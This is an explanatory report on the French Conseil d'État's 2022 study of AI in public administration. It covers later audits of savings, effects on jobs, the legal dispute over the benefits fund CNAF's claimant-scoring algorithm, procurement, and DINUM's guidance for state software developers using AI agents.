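# The French Conseil d'État's 2022 recommendations for using AI in public administration

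## The study and its case for using more AI

The Conseil d'État's *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022) is a study of how French public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) and how they should use it. The Conseil d'État is France's highest administrative court, the court of last resort for disputes between people and the state. It also advises the government on law and publishes studies of public policy. Its general assembly adopted the study on 31 March 2022, and the court released it on 30 August with a press release, *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), whose title gives the thesis that the state should commit to AI to improve public service. The Conseil d'État recommends that ministries, local authorities and social security bodies adopt AI deliberately and sooner than they had been doing, provided that people can trust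 the systems, that officials choose the uses with care, and that the state finds the staff, data and machines.

In the letter requesting the study, the Prime Minister took it as settled that the public sector could not stay out of the spread of AI, but left open how it should take part. He asked for an overview of existing tools, an estimate of how much AI could improve the quality of public action in fields such as health, justice, education and tax inspection, and the conditions for using it well.

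Unlike a judgment of the Conseil d'État, the study is not binding. The Conseil d'État called it a proposal and told readers not to expect a catalogue of measures with deadlines, new bodies and extra money. It also chose to set out the opportunities before the risks, contrary to what it saw as the habit of lawyers who write on the subject. The working group included the national coordinator for AI and officials from DINUM, the state's interministerial digital directorate, so people whose job was to promote public AI helped write the case for it. The group also heard from others, including the national ombudsman for rights, the data protection authority (CNIL), public-service unions and Google.

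The study came out three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Conseil d'État knew of programs that write text or computer code, but it declined to guess what AI would be able to do next. It reasoned that AI's capabilities can grow at an unexpected pace, but that they always spread through daily life more slowly than people imagine.

### What counts as AI

The Conseil d'État used a broad definition of AI. It included machine learning, in which a program works from examples (millions of pictures of cats, say) to derive the features that identify a cat. It also included systems whose rules people write by hand, as long as the software has some latitude in finding a satisfactory or optimal solution to a complex problem. The European Commission had taken much the same approach in its draft AI Act, the EU regulation on AI systems then under negotiation. A common narrower definition admits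 only machine learning. Some people call any computer system AI, while others reserve the term for what computers cannot yet do and stop applying it to a system once engineers have mastered it.

Because the study defines AI broadly, part of its case rests on older forms of automation rather than machine learning. One of its examples of successful AI is the system that issues vehicle registration certificates, which checks applications against fixed rules. The Conseil d'État thought it mattered little whether an administration met a need with AI or ordinary software, as long as it did so at a fair cost.

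France had no register of public AI systems, and the definition of AI was so broad that a complete register would have listed almost every computer system the state owns. The Conseil d'État therefore collected examples, mostly of machine-learning and statistical systems, from documents, hearings and written contributions. It also sent a questionnaire to public bodies of every kind, and 45 replied. More than 80 per cent of them planned to use an AI system soon, and more than 90 per cent agreed that AI could noticeably improve their performance. But answering was voluntary, and the Conseil d'État warned that the respondents were probably the bodies already convinced of AI's value.

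### Uneven and mostly experimental use

The survey found no field of public action closed to AI, and the Conseil d'État saw no reason in principle why any should be. The fire and rescue service of the Doubs, in eastern France, runs a system that uses 1,200 variables, including weather and road traffic, to forecast demand for its crews between one hour and three days ahead. Around Toulouse, a waste authority put sensors in more than 200 skips and cut lorry trips by about 7 per cent. The tax directorate, the DGFiP, began using AI in 2014 to help choose which taxpayers to inspect. By 2022 it used 180 risk factors, 30 of which an AI system had identified from past audits and outside data, though staff still set the local inspection strategies. The directorate had also made the share of audits planned with AI a performance indicator, which measures how much it uses the tool but not the tool's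 findings.

Most other projects were small or still on trial. AI for control, which targets inspections, fraud or offences, was the most developed because administrations can easily see the return on it. AI for services, which helps people obtain information, benefits or care, was less developed, and AI for internal work such as human resources barely existed. Fully automated decisions were rare.

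The Conseil d'État compared France with other countries using data from AI Watch, a European Commission project that had examined 230 public-sector cases. AI Watch classed three as radical change. Most of the others were fairly crude tools that administrations had tested in controlled settings, and AI Watch found little evidence of significant social or economic effects. French projects made up 5 per cent of the 230 cases, and 8 per cent of a longer list of 376 that AI Watch had compiled by September 2021. The Conseil d'État concluded that France was neither behind nor ahead of its neighbours. That conclusion is generous, since France has about 15 per cent of the Union's population, but a list of known cases depends as much on what administrations publicised as on what they did.

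The hearings and the questionnaire also showed what held administrations back. They lacked usable data and the time and money to clean the data they had. Managers who expected a guaranteed result had little patience with a method that works by trial and error. Officials worried about the law, above all the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation), and about having to answer for decisions that nobody could explain. They also worried about cyberattacks and resistance from staff and the public. More than half of the 45 respondents said that nobody had shown AI projects to be useful. The Conseil d'État took this as a sign of past failures or a fear of future ones, though the respondents' assessment may also have been correct.

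Use has grown considerably since then but is still uneven. In *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*, Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026), inspectors from three state inspectorates, report that DINUM knows of more than 140 AI products in central government, and that the number of projects per ministry ranges from none to 74. Nine in ten metropolitan authorities have started on AI, while 73 per cent of communes with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have no project at all. The inspectors add that up to 40 per cent of public employees may be using AI tools without authorisation, a figure they take from a 2025 survey of local authorities and extend to the whole public sector. In 2022 the Conseil d'État had expected the pace of adoption to depend above all on public leaders, but many employees did not wait for their leaders once general-purpose chatbots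 were easily available.

### The performance argument

The Conseil d'État bases its case first on the quality of public service and second on money. It argues that AI would improve decisions, because an administration that can analyse far more data than its staff could read should notice needs and problems earlier. For example, Signaux faibles ("weak signals"), a machine-learning system trained on financial and business data from several public bodies, flags firms with more than ten employees that are heading for trouble, so that the state can step in before they fail. The Conseil d'État concedes that in some fields, such as finding tumours on X-rays, the best experts may still match the machine, but says the machine does better than the average practitioner "without any doubt". It offers no measurement to support this.

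Automated services also stay open at night. During the Covid-19 crisis, the chatbot of URSSAF Caisse nationale, the head of the network that collects social security contributions, answered a million simple questions, which employees working office hours could not have done. That figure doesn't measure how many answers were right or spared somebody a phone call. A service that is always available online also helps most those who are comfortable online. *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* argues that earlier efforts to put procedures online simplified life for many French people but also made the state more distant and its schemes harder to reach. It adds that AI could help repair this if administrations used it to anticipate what people need.

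Another benefit is speed. Software can check documents, verify that an applicant's income falls below a ceiling, and sort files by priority. The Conseil d'État asked who would turn down getting housing benefit in days instead of weeks. It saw most promise in automating favourable decisions, where a mistake harms the applicant least and the administration can correct it. The administration has four months to withdraw an unlawful decision, with no time limit in cases of fraud.

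The Conseil d'État argued that AI could help public bodies treat people more equally. An unbiased program is not influenced by a person's accent, clothes or manner, and using a single program can bring consistency where separate offices now decide similar cases differently, for example on income support. But a program can have biases of its own, and its indifference is a serious defect where an official needs empathy to understand a situation. Some differences between offices are also legitimate because elected local authorities made different choices, so the Conseil d'État wanted convergence only where nothing justifies the difference.

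The Conseil d'État also argued that AI could help the administration spare citizens the complexity of its rules. French governments have often promised to simplify the rules and have mostly failed, partly because people also want decisions that fit their own case, which requires detailed rules. Either citizens or officials have to deal with the resulting complexity, and AI could let the administration take it on. The vehicle registration system, for example, applies the rules, fetches the information that the state already holds and issues the certificate. A person needs to look at a case only when the system finds an obstacle. The danger is that officials will write more complicated rules once they no longer have to deal with the complexity themselves. The Conseil d'État therefore wanted administrations to look for rules they could abolish before they automated any. It also noted that the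 registration system malfunctioned when it was new.

Another argument for using more AI is that the state risks falling behind others who already use it. People are used to the digital service they get from banks and insurers, and will compare the state's service with it. Inspectors face companies that use AI, and some offences can hardly be detected on a large scale without it. This argument holds even if AI improves ordinary public services only modestly.

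The Conseil d'État complained that public debate focuses on staff savings and leaves out material ones, such as those from street lamps that light up for pedestrians but not for cats. It also expected public orders to bring business to French technology firms. It estimated the French market for digital services to public bodies at around €15 billion a year, but admitted that it could not tell how much of this was AI.

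The Conseil d'État argued against waiting for cheaper and better tools, because administrations need years to hire specialists, improve their data and learn from their mistakes. It warned that without a push from the top, France would be left with a few advanced services and no way to help the others catch up. It also thought that a citizen who sued for a "right to AI" would have little chance of forcing an administration to adopt it, though that chance was growing as the tools became common.

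Almost every step of the study's argument depends on AI systems being well chosen, well designed and well deployed. Few people would object to systems that meet those conditions. A minister with a limited budget needs to know how often French administrations' systems meet them, and in 2022 there was very little evidence on that.

### What later evaluations measured

The most detailed evidence comes from *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), an audit of the finance ministry by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. It examined 35 AI systems that the ministry had developed or planned between 2018 and 2023, which had cost about €66 million since 2015. A state modernisation fund had helped pay for five of them in return for a commitment to save money. Together, these five were supposed to save €46.6 million in 2022, but the ministry reported savings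 of €20.4 million.

| System | Task | Savings expected in 2022 (€m) | Savings reported (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFVR | Selecting tax audits | 27.8 | 16.3 |
| Econtact | Answering taxpayers' questions | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| ClaudIA and IA CHD | Answering suppliers' questions; checking state spending | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Foncier innovant | Finding undeclared pools and buildings | 10.5 | No data |

The systems achieved 56 per cent of their target, excluding Foncier innovant, for which the tax directorate sent no usable figures. Part of the shortfall is probably due to forecasts that were too high. For CFVR, officials had valued each post saved at €79,400 a year, but the actual figure in 2022 was €36,000. Even so, at the 2022 rate, the savings from five systems would repay the cost of all 35 in a little over three years, although most of the contracts do not make clear whether the planned staff cuts allowed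 for the work of maintaining the software.

Foncier innovant, which the Conseil d'État had mentioned in 2022 as a new project, shows how a gain at one stage can create work at the next. It raised the number of taxed swimming pools in the trial départements by 20,356, or 5.7 per cent. It also produced many false alarms, more than the land registry's surveyors do, and employees had to remove these before they could handle the genuine cases. The tax directorate had forecast €130 million a year in extra local revenue by 2022. The nine trial départements brought in €4.4 million of lasting revenue that year and €5.7 million in back taxes, and the directorate later lowered its national forecast to €40 million.

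The Cour des comptes described a similar risk with chatbots. By making it easier to contact an office, they can increase the total number of requests, including difficult ones only a person can answer. Results so far are mixed. ClaudIA, which helps suppliers who invoice the state, handled a rise from 20,000 to 100,000 queries a month without extra staff. Econtact satisfied 50 per cent of its users in 2023, against a target of 65 per cent. It was the only one of the five systems with a target for user satisfaction, which is odd if better service is the main reason for having them.

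Most of the systems were not built to save money, so savings are also a poor measure of them. LLaMendements, for instance, sorts and summarises parliamentary amendments. Members tabled 85,345 of them between June 2022 and January 2024, and the teams that handle them coped without extra staff. The Conseil d'État had this kind of benefit in mind, but it is harder to measure than savings.

More recent results are encouraging where administrations have measured them. Letier and colleagues report that staff who answer people's comments on public services through the programme Services publics + cut their average reply time from 19 days to 3 with the help of AI document tools, while satisfaction rose. In Plaisir, a town west of Paris, the share of calls to municipal services that were lost fell from 55 per cent to 8 per cent. The finance ministry's legal department has halved the time it spends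 on documentary research. These are before-and-after comparisons, so organisational changes that came with the software may explain some of the improvement. The state's purchasing directorate expects its buyers to save more than 60 per cent of the time they spend looking for suppliers, but the finance ministry's record with forecasts is a reason for caution. The inspectors found that costs often exceed estimates and that the size of the productivity gains is still debated and hard to measure.

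### Public jobs

The Conseil d'État called the idea that AI would replace public employees en masse "purely theoretical" given the techniques of the day. It expected some posts to change and others to disappear, but could not estimate how many, partly because the numbers depend on politics. When software takes over a task, a government can keep the service as it was with fewer people, or keep the people and improve the service. The Conseil d'État insisted that this choice belongs to the public authorities.

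The Conseil d'État favoured using the time AI saves for work that needs more attention. A police officer who no longer types up interviews has more time for investigations and victims, and if a chatbot handles routine calls, a telephone agent can give proper attention to the hard ones. But the Conseil also noted that email had promised to save time and instead left people with too many messages. Employees who handle only difficult cases may wear out, and may need some simple work both as a rest and to stay able to do the job when the system fails. Redeployment without training and without planning agreed with the unions would be meaningless, and would cause some employees to suffer.

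In 2018 about 500 people selected cases for tax audits. According to the Cour des comptes, the directorate needed 427 fewer full-time posts for the same number of cases in 2023, and a team of 32 using CFVR's data-mining tools now prepares half of the selection for businesses and professionals and 30 per cent of that for individuals. The directorate gave up the posts, but when automation freed 25 employees in the ministry's work against money laundering and tax fraud, managers moved them to investigations. AI has therefore removed most of the posts in one narrow function, which is far from mass replacement but a larger effect than readers might expect from the word "theoretical".

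For the public sector as a whole, there are only estimates of exposure. Letier and colleagues used an International Labour Organization method that divides occupations into tasks and estimates how many of them AI could affect. They found that between 13 and 20 per cent of French public jobs, mainly administrative and support posts, are significantly exposed. About half of public employees, such as teachers in front of a class and police officers on patrol, are hardly exposed. The inspectors stress that exposure predicts neither productivity gains nor job losses, since AI may take over part of a job and make the rest more effective.

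The Conseil d'État heard officials from the public-service federations of the CFDT, Force ouvrière and UNSA, among other unions, but its pages on jobs attribute no position to any of them. It wanted unions to have a larger role, with real consultation on strategy within and across ministries instead of occasional presentations of single projects to a staff committee. But in 2024 the Cour des comptes found that the finance ministry's bodies for dialogue with staff hardly dealt with AI, and that the ministry had begun to assess the effects on its occupations only in 2023. Two years later, Letier and colleagues still described such dialogue as uncommon across the administration and recommended that every public body strengthen it.

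## When the administration should and should not use AI

The Conseil d'État wanted French public bodies to share a doctrine of use (*doctrine d'emploi*), or guidance on when and for what purposes to use AI. It wanted officials to develop an "AI reflex" and consider AI whenever they had a problem to solve, but to reject it if something simpler would do.

### Choosing projects

AI is one of several tools open to an administration, and often not the best one. The Conseil d'État advised officials to prefer the simplest technique that meets the need. A neural network with a hundred layers is unnecessary if hand-written rules or a logistic regression (a standard statistical method for estimating how likely something is) would work, and quite often a spreadsheet is enough. In 2026, Letier and colleagues similarly called AI a major means of transforming public action, but not an automatic or exclusive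 one.

AI also cannot make up for a badly run service. When offices keep their data to themselves or the rules keep changing, this causes as many problems for software as for officials. A law that applies to few people does not produce enough cases for machine learning, and programmers struggle to turn a law full of exceptions and vague terms into rules a computer can follow. This is another reason to remove needless complexity from a procedure before automating it.

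Before adopting a system, an administration should weigh the benefits against the drawbacks and record the reasons for its choice. The drawbacks include expense, staff time, environmental damage and interference with people's rights. A simple tool needs only a brief analysis, while a complex system that uses sensitive data needs a thorough one. The state's methods for this analysis were still incomplete in 2026. Letier and colleagues recommended that DINUM adapt MAREVA, a method for estimating the value of projects, to AI, and that project teams involve users in assessing the gains.

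The Conseil d'État suggested that each public body begin with one or two modest systems that would show what AI can do. Meanwhile, each department could spend a few hours breaking its procedures into tasks and rating how easy and worthwhile each would be to automate. An administration should redesign whole services around AI only after completing and evaluating a few projects.

The Conseil d'État wanted administrations to treat some failed projects as a normal part of learning, unless they had invested too much for failure to be acceptable. Its example was DataJust, software that a March 2020 decree allowed the justice ministry to develop. The software would search appeal court decisions on personal injury and extract the sums that victims claimed, the other side offered and the courts awarded. The ministry hoped to publish an indicative guide to compensation, which would help victims assess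 an offer and show judges what other courts usually award.

A law firm and others challenged the decree, but the Conseil d'État, ruling as a court, upheld it in December 2021. The ministry still abandoned DataJust after two years. The software was technically difficult and needed considerable resources, which the ministry lacked, to work acceptably well. Many lawyers also had serious reservations about it. It was an ambitious first project, covering both the civil and the administrative appeal courts. The Conseil d'État recommended reviewing the project's contracts, skills, aims and management without assigning blame.

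### Automated decisions

French law generally forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. An exception allows them for individual administrative decisions if, among other conditions, the administration tells the person that it used an algorithm. The person can then ask for an understandable explanation of the algorithm's rules and how the administration applied them. The exception does not apply to decisions under the EU directive on police and criminal justice, or to court rulings that assess someone's behaviour.

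The Conseil d'État opposed any ban in principle on automated decisions. It preferred automating decisions that favour the applicant, provided they do not harm a third party or seriously damage a public interest. Granting housing benefit meets this condition more easily than granting a building permit, which may harm the neighbours. It also favoured automation where the law leaves the administration no discretion and officials only have to apply precise rules to objective facts.

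Suppose someone claims housing benefit. The software collects the claimant's income, rent and household details and compares them with the legal conditions. If the claim meets every condition, the software grants the benefit, calculates the amount and notifies the claimant that an algorithm made the decision. If the income appears too high or two records disagree, it passes the file to an official, because a wrongful refusal could leave the claimant unable to pay the rent. The official can ask for documents, correct mistakes and listen to the claimant before deciding.

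The Conseil d'État's criteria would allow more automation than a design that leaves every refusal to a person. If the law sets a fixed income ceiling, for example, the administration may have to refuse anyone above it, and a computer can compare a claimant's income with the ceiling as well as an official can. But leaving every refusal to a person is more cautious, because some facts that seem objective, such as whether a claimant lives alone, can be hard to establish.

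### Guidelines instead of a new law

With the AI Act's obligations still years away, the Conseil d'État recommended that public bodies begin to apply the main requirements early, for four reasons:

- It would build trust immediately, because French law hardly regulated AI systems that used no personal data, even when they had serious effects on people.
- The state would have to make some choices under the AI Act anyway, such as how to organise supervision, and could avoid the haste with which it had adapted French law to the GDPR.
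- Administrations could spread out the work of complying, which would reduce costs and mistakes. Syntec, a trade body, had estimated that the GDPR cost French companies almost €1 billion a year in 2018.
- Systems already in use would come under the AI Act once an administration changed them substantially, and the change would be easier if the original system already met the requirements.

The Conseil d'État did not want a new framework law on AI. If the law covered private companies, it would put French firms at a disadvantage against other European ones. It might also be poorly suited to some kinds of AI, hold back their development, and weaken France's position in the AI Act negotiations. And it would lead to lawsuits, especially if its terms were unclear.

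It proposed guidelines instead, which would bring together the state's strategy, the doctrine of use and practical advice on designing and running systems. The guidelines would also explain how the existing laws fit together, which many administrations found hard to work out. DINUM would supervise their use in central government, and local authorities could draw on them. The Conseil d'État wanted Parliament, companies and other interested groups to help write them, and set out seven principles on which to build them:

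- **Human primacy:** AI must benefit people, and a person must supervise it and answer for its failures.
- **Performance:** the system must do its task well, and above all accurately.
- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** the system must not treat groups unfairly, and everyone must have access to the service.
- **Transparency:** people must be able to learn that an administration uses an algorithm and how it works.
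- **Security:** the administration must protect the system against cyberattacks.
- **Environmental sustainability:** the administration must take account of the system's environmental cost.
- **Strategic autonomy:** the state must keep control of its systems and its most important data.

These principles can conflict. A more complex model may be more accurate, but it is harder to explain and uses more energy. Correcting a bias can also make a model less accurate. The Conseil d'État would let an administration use a system that falls short of one requirement if the benefits make up for the shortfall and the administration takes steps to limit the harm.

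The Conseil d'État was wary of banning particular uses of AI, although it thought the guidelines could list systems the state would refuse to deploy. It thought the GDPR probably already ruled out social scoring. It opposed a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in public places because the police might need it to find an abducted child or a known terrorist in a crowd. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans police use of this technology in principle but allows exceptions for such cases.

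Guidelines give people fewer grounds to sue than a law would, which benefits administrations and disadvantages people harmed by a faulty system. The Conseil d'État recognised that nobody would trust public AI without an effective right to go to court. It pointed out that French judges already hear challenges to general documents from public authorities that significantly affect people.

### Balancing service and control

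Because control systems were the most developed, the Conseil d'État feared that people would come to see all public AI as a means of coercion. Of the 230 European cases AI Watch had examined, 20 per cent were for control and only 5 per cent for delivering benefits, although another 38 per cent dealt with relations with users, citizen participation and general services. The Conseil advised administrations not to deploy control systems until the public and their own staff were ready to accept them, and to invest in service systems at the same time.

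Ideally, each policy would use AI both for control and to help people. A benefits office that uses AI to look for fraud would also use it to find people who are not receiving benefits they are entitled to. A tax office would look for people who overpaid because they overlooked a tax credit, and the police would use digital traces to clear suspects as well as to arrest them. The Conseil d'État said that this would give people a truer picture of what AI can do, and denied that it was a way of manipulating the public into accepting control.

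In its 2022 study, the Conseil d'État argued that public systems may interfere with people's rights more than commercial ones, because they serve the general interest, which includes the careful use of public money. But elsewhere it noted that people cannot choose another administration or do without essential services, so they expect more of the state than of a company.

### The dispute over scoring claimants

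La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, doubts that safeguards can make control systems acceptable. Its main example is the algorithm of CNAF, the national fund that heads the network of family benefits offices (CAFs). The algorithm gives claimants a risk score that helps the offices choose whom to check. According to the association's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, CNAF analyses data on 32 million people and calculates 13 million scores a month. Factors that raise the score include a low income, unemployment, and receipt of minimum-income or disability benefits.

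In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France, challenged CNAF's scoring algorithm before the Conseil d'État, which had written the study. The study had foreseen challenges to the use of a system itself, not just to one of its results. The plaintiffs argue that the scoring breaches article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, and that CNAF processes far more personal data than its purpose justifies. They also argue that the algorithm discriminates directly against women, because it targets single-parent families, and indirectly against other groups, because criteria that look neutral put them at a disadvantage.

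Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. They want the Conseil d'État to refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling would apply across the EU. La Quadrature du Net reported in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the coalition had given the court an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, according to the coalition, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected the written stage to close at the end of January and a public hearing in the spring. The plaintiffs filed a further brief in February.

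That brief was partly about secrecy. CNAF had earlier refused to release its current code, saying that fraudsters could use the criteria to make fraudulent claims (quoted by CGT Finances, a union federation). On 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model, which it had just begun to use. Five days later, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out, it told the court that the code of the current version had to remain secret. The publication weakens the earlier argument, since CNAF evidently came to regard the risk as tolerable.

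CNAF replies that it needs some way to check claims. According to minutes published by CNAF (2025), its director, Nicolas Grivel, told its ethics committee that benefits depend on what claimants declare, which leaves room for error and fraud, and that fraud harms the people who need the system. CNAF (2026) says the algorithm helps inspectors find files with a high risk of overpayment. The offices also select files in other ways, for example when records are inconsistent. CNAF (2026) adds that it has adopted a charter on algorithms and that its ethics committee includes claimants' associations and outside experts.

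CNAF also uses its data to find people who may be missing a benefit, notably the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for workers on low pay. This is close to the balance that the Conseil d'État recommended, but the scoring model targets only overpayments. CNAF (2025) defends this by arguing that 90 per cent of underpayments are corrected over time, compared with 40 per cent of overpayments. That comparison leaves out people who never apply, because an unclaimed benefit does not count as an underpayment.

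The replies do not settle whether good predictions justify checking some people more than others. Benefits that vary with a person's income and family situation are easy to get wrong, and they go mostly to people with little money. A model that predicts overpayments accurately will therefore tend to flag poor people for checks, and human review of each file doesn't change who gets checked.

The obvious alternative is to choose files at random. CNAF's own ethics working group thought a debate on this would be hard to avoid. In notes published by CNAF (2025), the group recorded a high risk of litigation over such models in Europe and said the Council of Europe had been urging authorities since 2017 to abandon them. Some deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, proposed an amendment to require random checks wherever nothing suggests fraud.

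Random checks would share the burden more evenly, but if the model works at all, they would find fewer large overpayments for the same effort. CNAF (2026) reports that the offices carried out 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected €508.8 million of fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These headline results do not show how many fewer large overpayments random checks would find, because the great majority of checks are automatic comparisons of records and the total does not separate the fraud that inspectors found through scoring. CNAF may also be able to prevent errors by filling in declarations in advance. It now does this for some declarations, and claimants accept 96 per cent of these unchanged, though they may not notice every mistake.

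Generative AI makes the dispute more pressing, because it can greatly reduce the staff time each check takes. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) includes an internal presentation from France Travail, the national employment agency, about a tool for checking whether people are looking for work. At first the tool would summarise a person's file and flag points for attention. It would not choose whom to check or contact anyone, and staff would decide on any penalty. France Travail expects the time saved to help it reach 1.5 million checks in 2027 with the same number of staff, about 400,000 more checks than in 2026.

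La Quadrature du Net argues that the cost of staff time used to limit the number of checks, and that AI removes this limit. It also fears that the tool could later select and question people itself. This is a prediction, though the presentation does include the goal of making checks systematic by 2030. Human decisions may also become a weaker safeguard as each employee handles more files, because an employee with less time for each file is more likely to accept the software's summary.

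La Quadrature du Net (2026) has similar doubts about written safeguards. In November 2026 it announced a lawsuit over information sharing between the police and benefits offices, arguing that the protocols meant to regulate it impose no real limits. The lawsuit concerns data sharing, not AI, but a scoring system also depends on rules about which data officials may use.

### DINUM's guidance and doctrines

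The administration has since issued several guidance documents, many of them in response to generative AI, which the study hardly discussed. In a written answer to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said that its strategy for the controlled use of generative AI dated from 2023 and that DINUM was in charge of it. Ministries have also made their own rules. CFDT Interco (2026), a union federation, describes the interior ministry's framework, which offers staff AI tools on infrastructure that the ministry controls.

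DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) gives state employees a common framework without regulatory force, which is close to the legal form that the Conseil d'État wanted for its guidelines. The guide covers how employees use AI in their own work, but the Conseil d'État also wanted guidance on whether an administration should build a system at all.

DINUM has also begun to issue numbered AI doctrines. *Doctrine IA n°2* (3 December 2026) covers the use of AI to develop software for the state, except for classified systems and some military and cyberdefence systems. Rules 1 to 17 are mandatory, and rules 18 to 20 are guidance. Under rule 1, a person remains responsible for every change to the shared code, the tests and the software in service. Developers may rely heavily on an AI agent to write and review code, but a person must approve each change based on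 evidence proportionate to the risk.

Other rules require administrations to isolate AI agents from other systems, keep secrets such as passwords out of their reach, and make sure that development can continue without AI. An agent may not alter the logs or change the process for testing and releasing software on its own. Contractors must follow these rules too.

The doctrine applies several of the study's principles, above all human primacy and security, and, like the study, avoids general bans. DINUM forbids commercial AI tools on outside infrastructure wherever an agent might gain access to sensitive information, but allows them elsewhere if no suitable state tool exists. It found that some developers were already using such tools secretly, sometimes paying for them themselves, and reasoned that a total ban would encourage more of this. Administrations must now buy and supervise the tools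 themselves and report on their use every six months.

Doctrine no. 2 is stricter than the guidelines the Conseil d'État proposed, but much narrower. It governs how the state writes software, not whether a benefits office should score claimants or let a computer refuse a claim.

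## Staff, suppliers, data and computing

In 2022 the Conseil d'État found that French public bodies were short of the people, data and computers they needed to carry out AI projects. A project's needs depend partly on whether the administration builds its system or buys one.

### Build or buy

The Conseil d'État gave no general answer on whether to build or buy AI systems, because the right choice depends on the skills, time and money available for each project. Building a system makes little sense when the market already offers one that staff could easily take over. It makes more sense when the administration wants to control a model from its training to its daily use. An administration can also do both, for example by buying a trained model and adjusting it to its own work. Disaster is most likely when the administration gives a complex and important system to a contractor whom none of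 its staff can supervise.

The Conseil d'État argued that outsourcing does not automatically save money. It quoted a January 2022 parliamentary report that found digital contractors often cost more per day than the state's own staff. AI systems also need maintenance, and often retraining, to stay accurate, so an administration may have to keep paying its contractor long after delivery. The Conseil d'État suggested making the contractor pay for retraining if it earns money from the same model elsewhere. It also warned of companies that develop a model at one public body's expense and then overcharge others for minor adaptations. In its view, a contract may forbid the company to resell the system to private customers but should never stop another administration from reusing it.

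An administration probably needs at least two or three AI engineers, a software developer and a data engineer to build even modest systems itself. The customs directorate had six AI engineers, a developer and a data engineer, and still relied heavily on contractors, though less than before.

Buying an AI system also takes staff, because somebody has to specify it, choose the supplier and check the work. The Conseil d'État uses a rule of thumb from the Cour des comptes that the client's project staff on custom software should equal 30 per cent of the contractor's. If the contractor assigns five people, about the minimum for a modest system, the administration needs one and a half full-time posts of its own. Outsourcing therefore frees at most three and a half posts, while the administration pays for all five of the contractor's people. Most local authorities have too few specialists to build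 a system or oversee a contractor, so they buy systems without being able to question what the supplier proposes.

Procurement law creates further difficulties. Young companies often lack the staff to prepare a bid and the financial strength that buyers demand. But the Conseil d'État thought that administrations made too little use of the flexibility they already had:

| Route | Advertising and competition | Main limit |
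|---|---|---|
| Research and development contract | Not required | Covers demonstration models, but not adapting a system to the buyer's own environment |
| Innovation partnership | Required | Covers development and later purchase, but only if the market has no suitable product |
| Innovative purchase | Not required | Contract had to be worth less than €100,000 before tax in 2022 |
| Central purchasing body | Handled by the purchasing body | May offer only one supplier |

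The government made the procedure for innovative purchases permanent in December 2021, after a three-year trial. The Conseil d'État thought the procedure's €100,000 limit would cover little more than a proof of concept for a fairly modest system. A partial count in autumn 2021 found only six AI projects that had used the procedure.

The government has since loosened procurement law. Echo du Mardi's *Commande publique* reports that a decree of 29 December 2025 raised some purchasing thresholds. AP-HP's *Décret n° 2025-1383 du 29 décembre 2025* summarises another decree, which lowered the cap on the minimum turnover that buyers may demand from bidders. The lower cap partly addresses the Conseil d'État's complaint about financial requirements.

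The government has also moved away from deciding case by case. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, described a circular issued on 5 February 2026. In it, the Prime Minister told administrations to share existing tools first, buy if they cannot share, and build only as a last resort. Numeum, the French digital industry's trade body, welcomed the clear instruction to turn to private suppliers when the state has no suitable tool in its statement *Digital public procurement*.

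The emphasis on sharing agrees with the study, but treating building as a last resort gives less weight than the study does to what teams learn from it. Amiel also said that the state would bring several hundred digital posts in-house from 2027, particularly in cybersecurity and AI, because it often pays contractors too much. These policies are compatible if the state buys finished products and uses its own staff to adapt and supervise them.

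### Training and recruitment

The Conseil d'État found that most public employees, including many senior ones, knew little or nothing about AI. It wanted every student at a public-service school to take a module of a few hours on what AI can do and its risks. Senior managers needed training immediately, because they approve projects and their lack of technical knowledge had led them to reject some systems and mismanage others. Staff would also need specific training before their administration introduced any sensitive system. The Conseil d'État wanted public bodies to organise these courses themselves so that the training reflected employees' actual work, and acknowledged that this would take extra money.

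In 2026 Letier and colleagues still recommended a training strategy, with a common course for users, project training for managers and technical courses for specialists. Training is now more necessary because general-purpose chatbots reach employees who have never taken part in an AI project. A few hours may be enough to explain how AI works, but probably not to teach someone to notice a plausible mistake in the summary of a long file.

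A June 2021 report by DINUM and INSEE, the national statistics institute, counted more than 2,000 data experts in central government, including 290 data scientists and 220 data engineers, and estimated that the state needed 400 more over two years. About two thirds of the existing experts worked at INSEE or in ministries' statistical services, mostly producing official statistics. The Conseil d'État wanted these services to recruit more people and train more of them as AI engineers.

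The Conseil d'État did not consider pay the main obstacle to hiring young experts, many of whom would accept slightly less to work for the public good. One state programme that hires digital specialists for fixed projects had more than 600 good applications for 39 places in its latest intake, and 64 per cent of its participants stayed in the administration afterwards. Keeping experienced people was harder. Their pay soon fell behind private salaries, managers rarely considered them for senior posts, and slow procedures wore them down. Many also wanted new challenges but found it hard to move between administrations. The Conseil d'État therefore wanted careers that span the whole public sector, mobile teams that help on particular projects, and AI centres in regional cities, where fewer employers compete for the same people.

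Staffing caps made hiring harder. An administration might win a grant for an AI project and still be unable to hire, because many grants excluded salaries and others covered them without raising the cap on posts. Project leaders then turned to expensive contractors. The Conseil d'État wanted grants to include staff costs and suggested giving administrations extra posts in advance, based on the savings their systems were expected to bring. This is risky, given that the finance ministry's systems later delivered little more than half of their expected savings.

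Amiel told the Assemblée nationale that he would reopen the question of pay for digital staff. This would address a problem the Conseil d'État saw for experienced staff, but it would not give them better careers.

### Sharing data

The Conseil d'État compared the state to an archipelago of poorly connected islands. Teams abandoned two of 21 AI projects supported by two state funding rounds because they could not get the data they needed.

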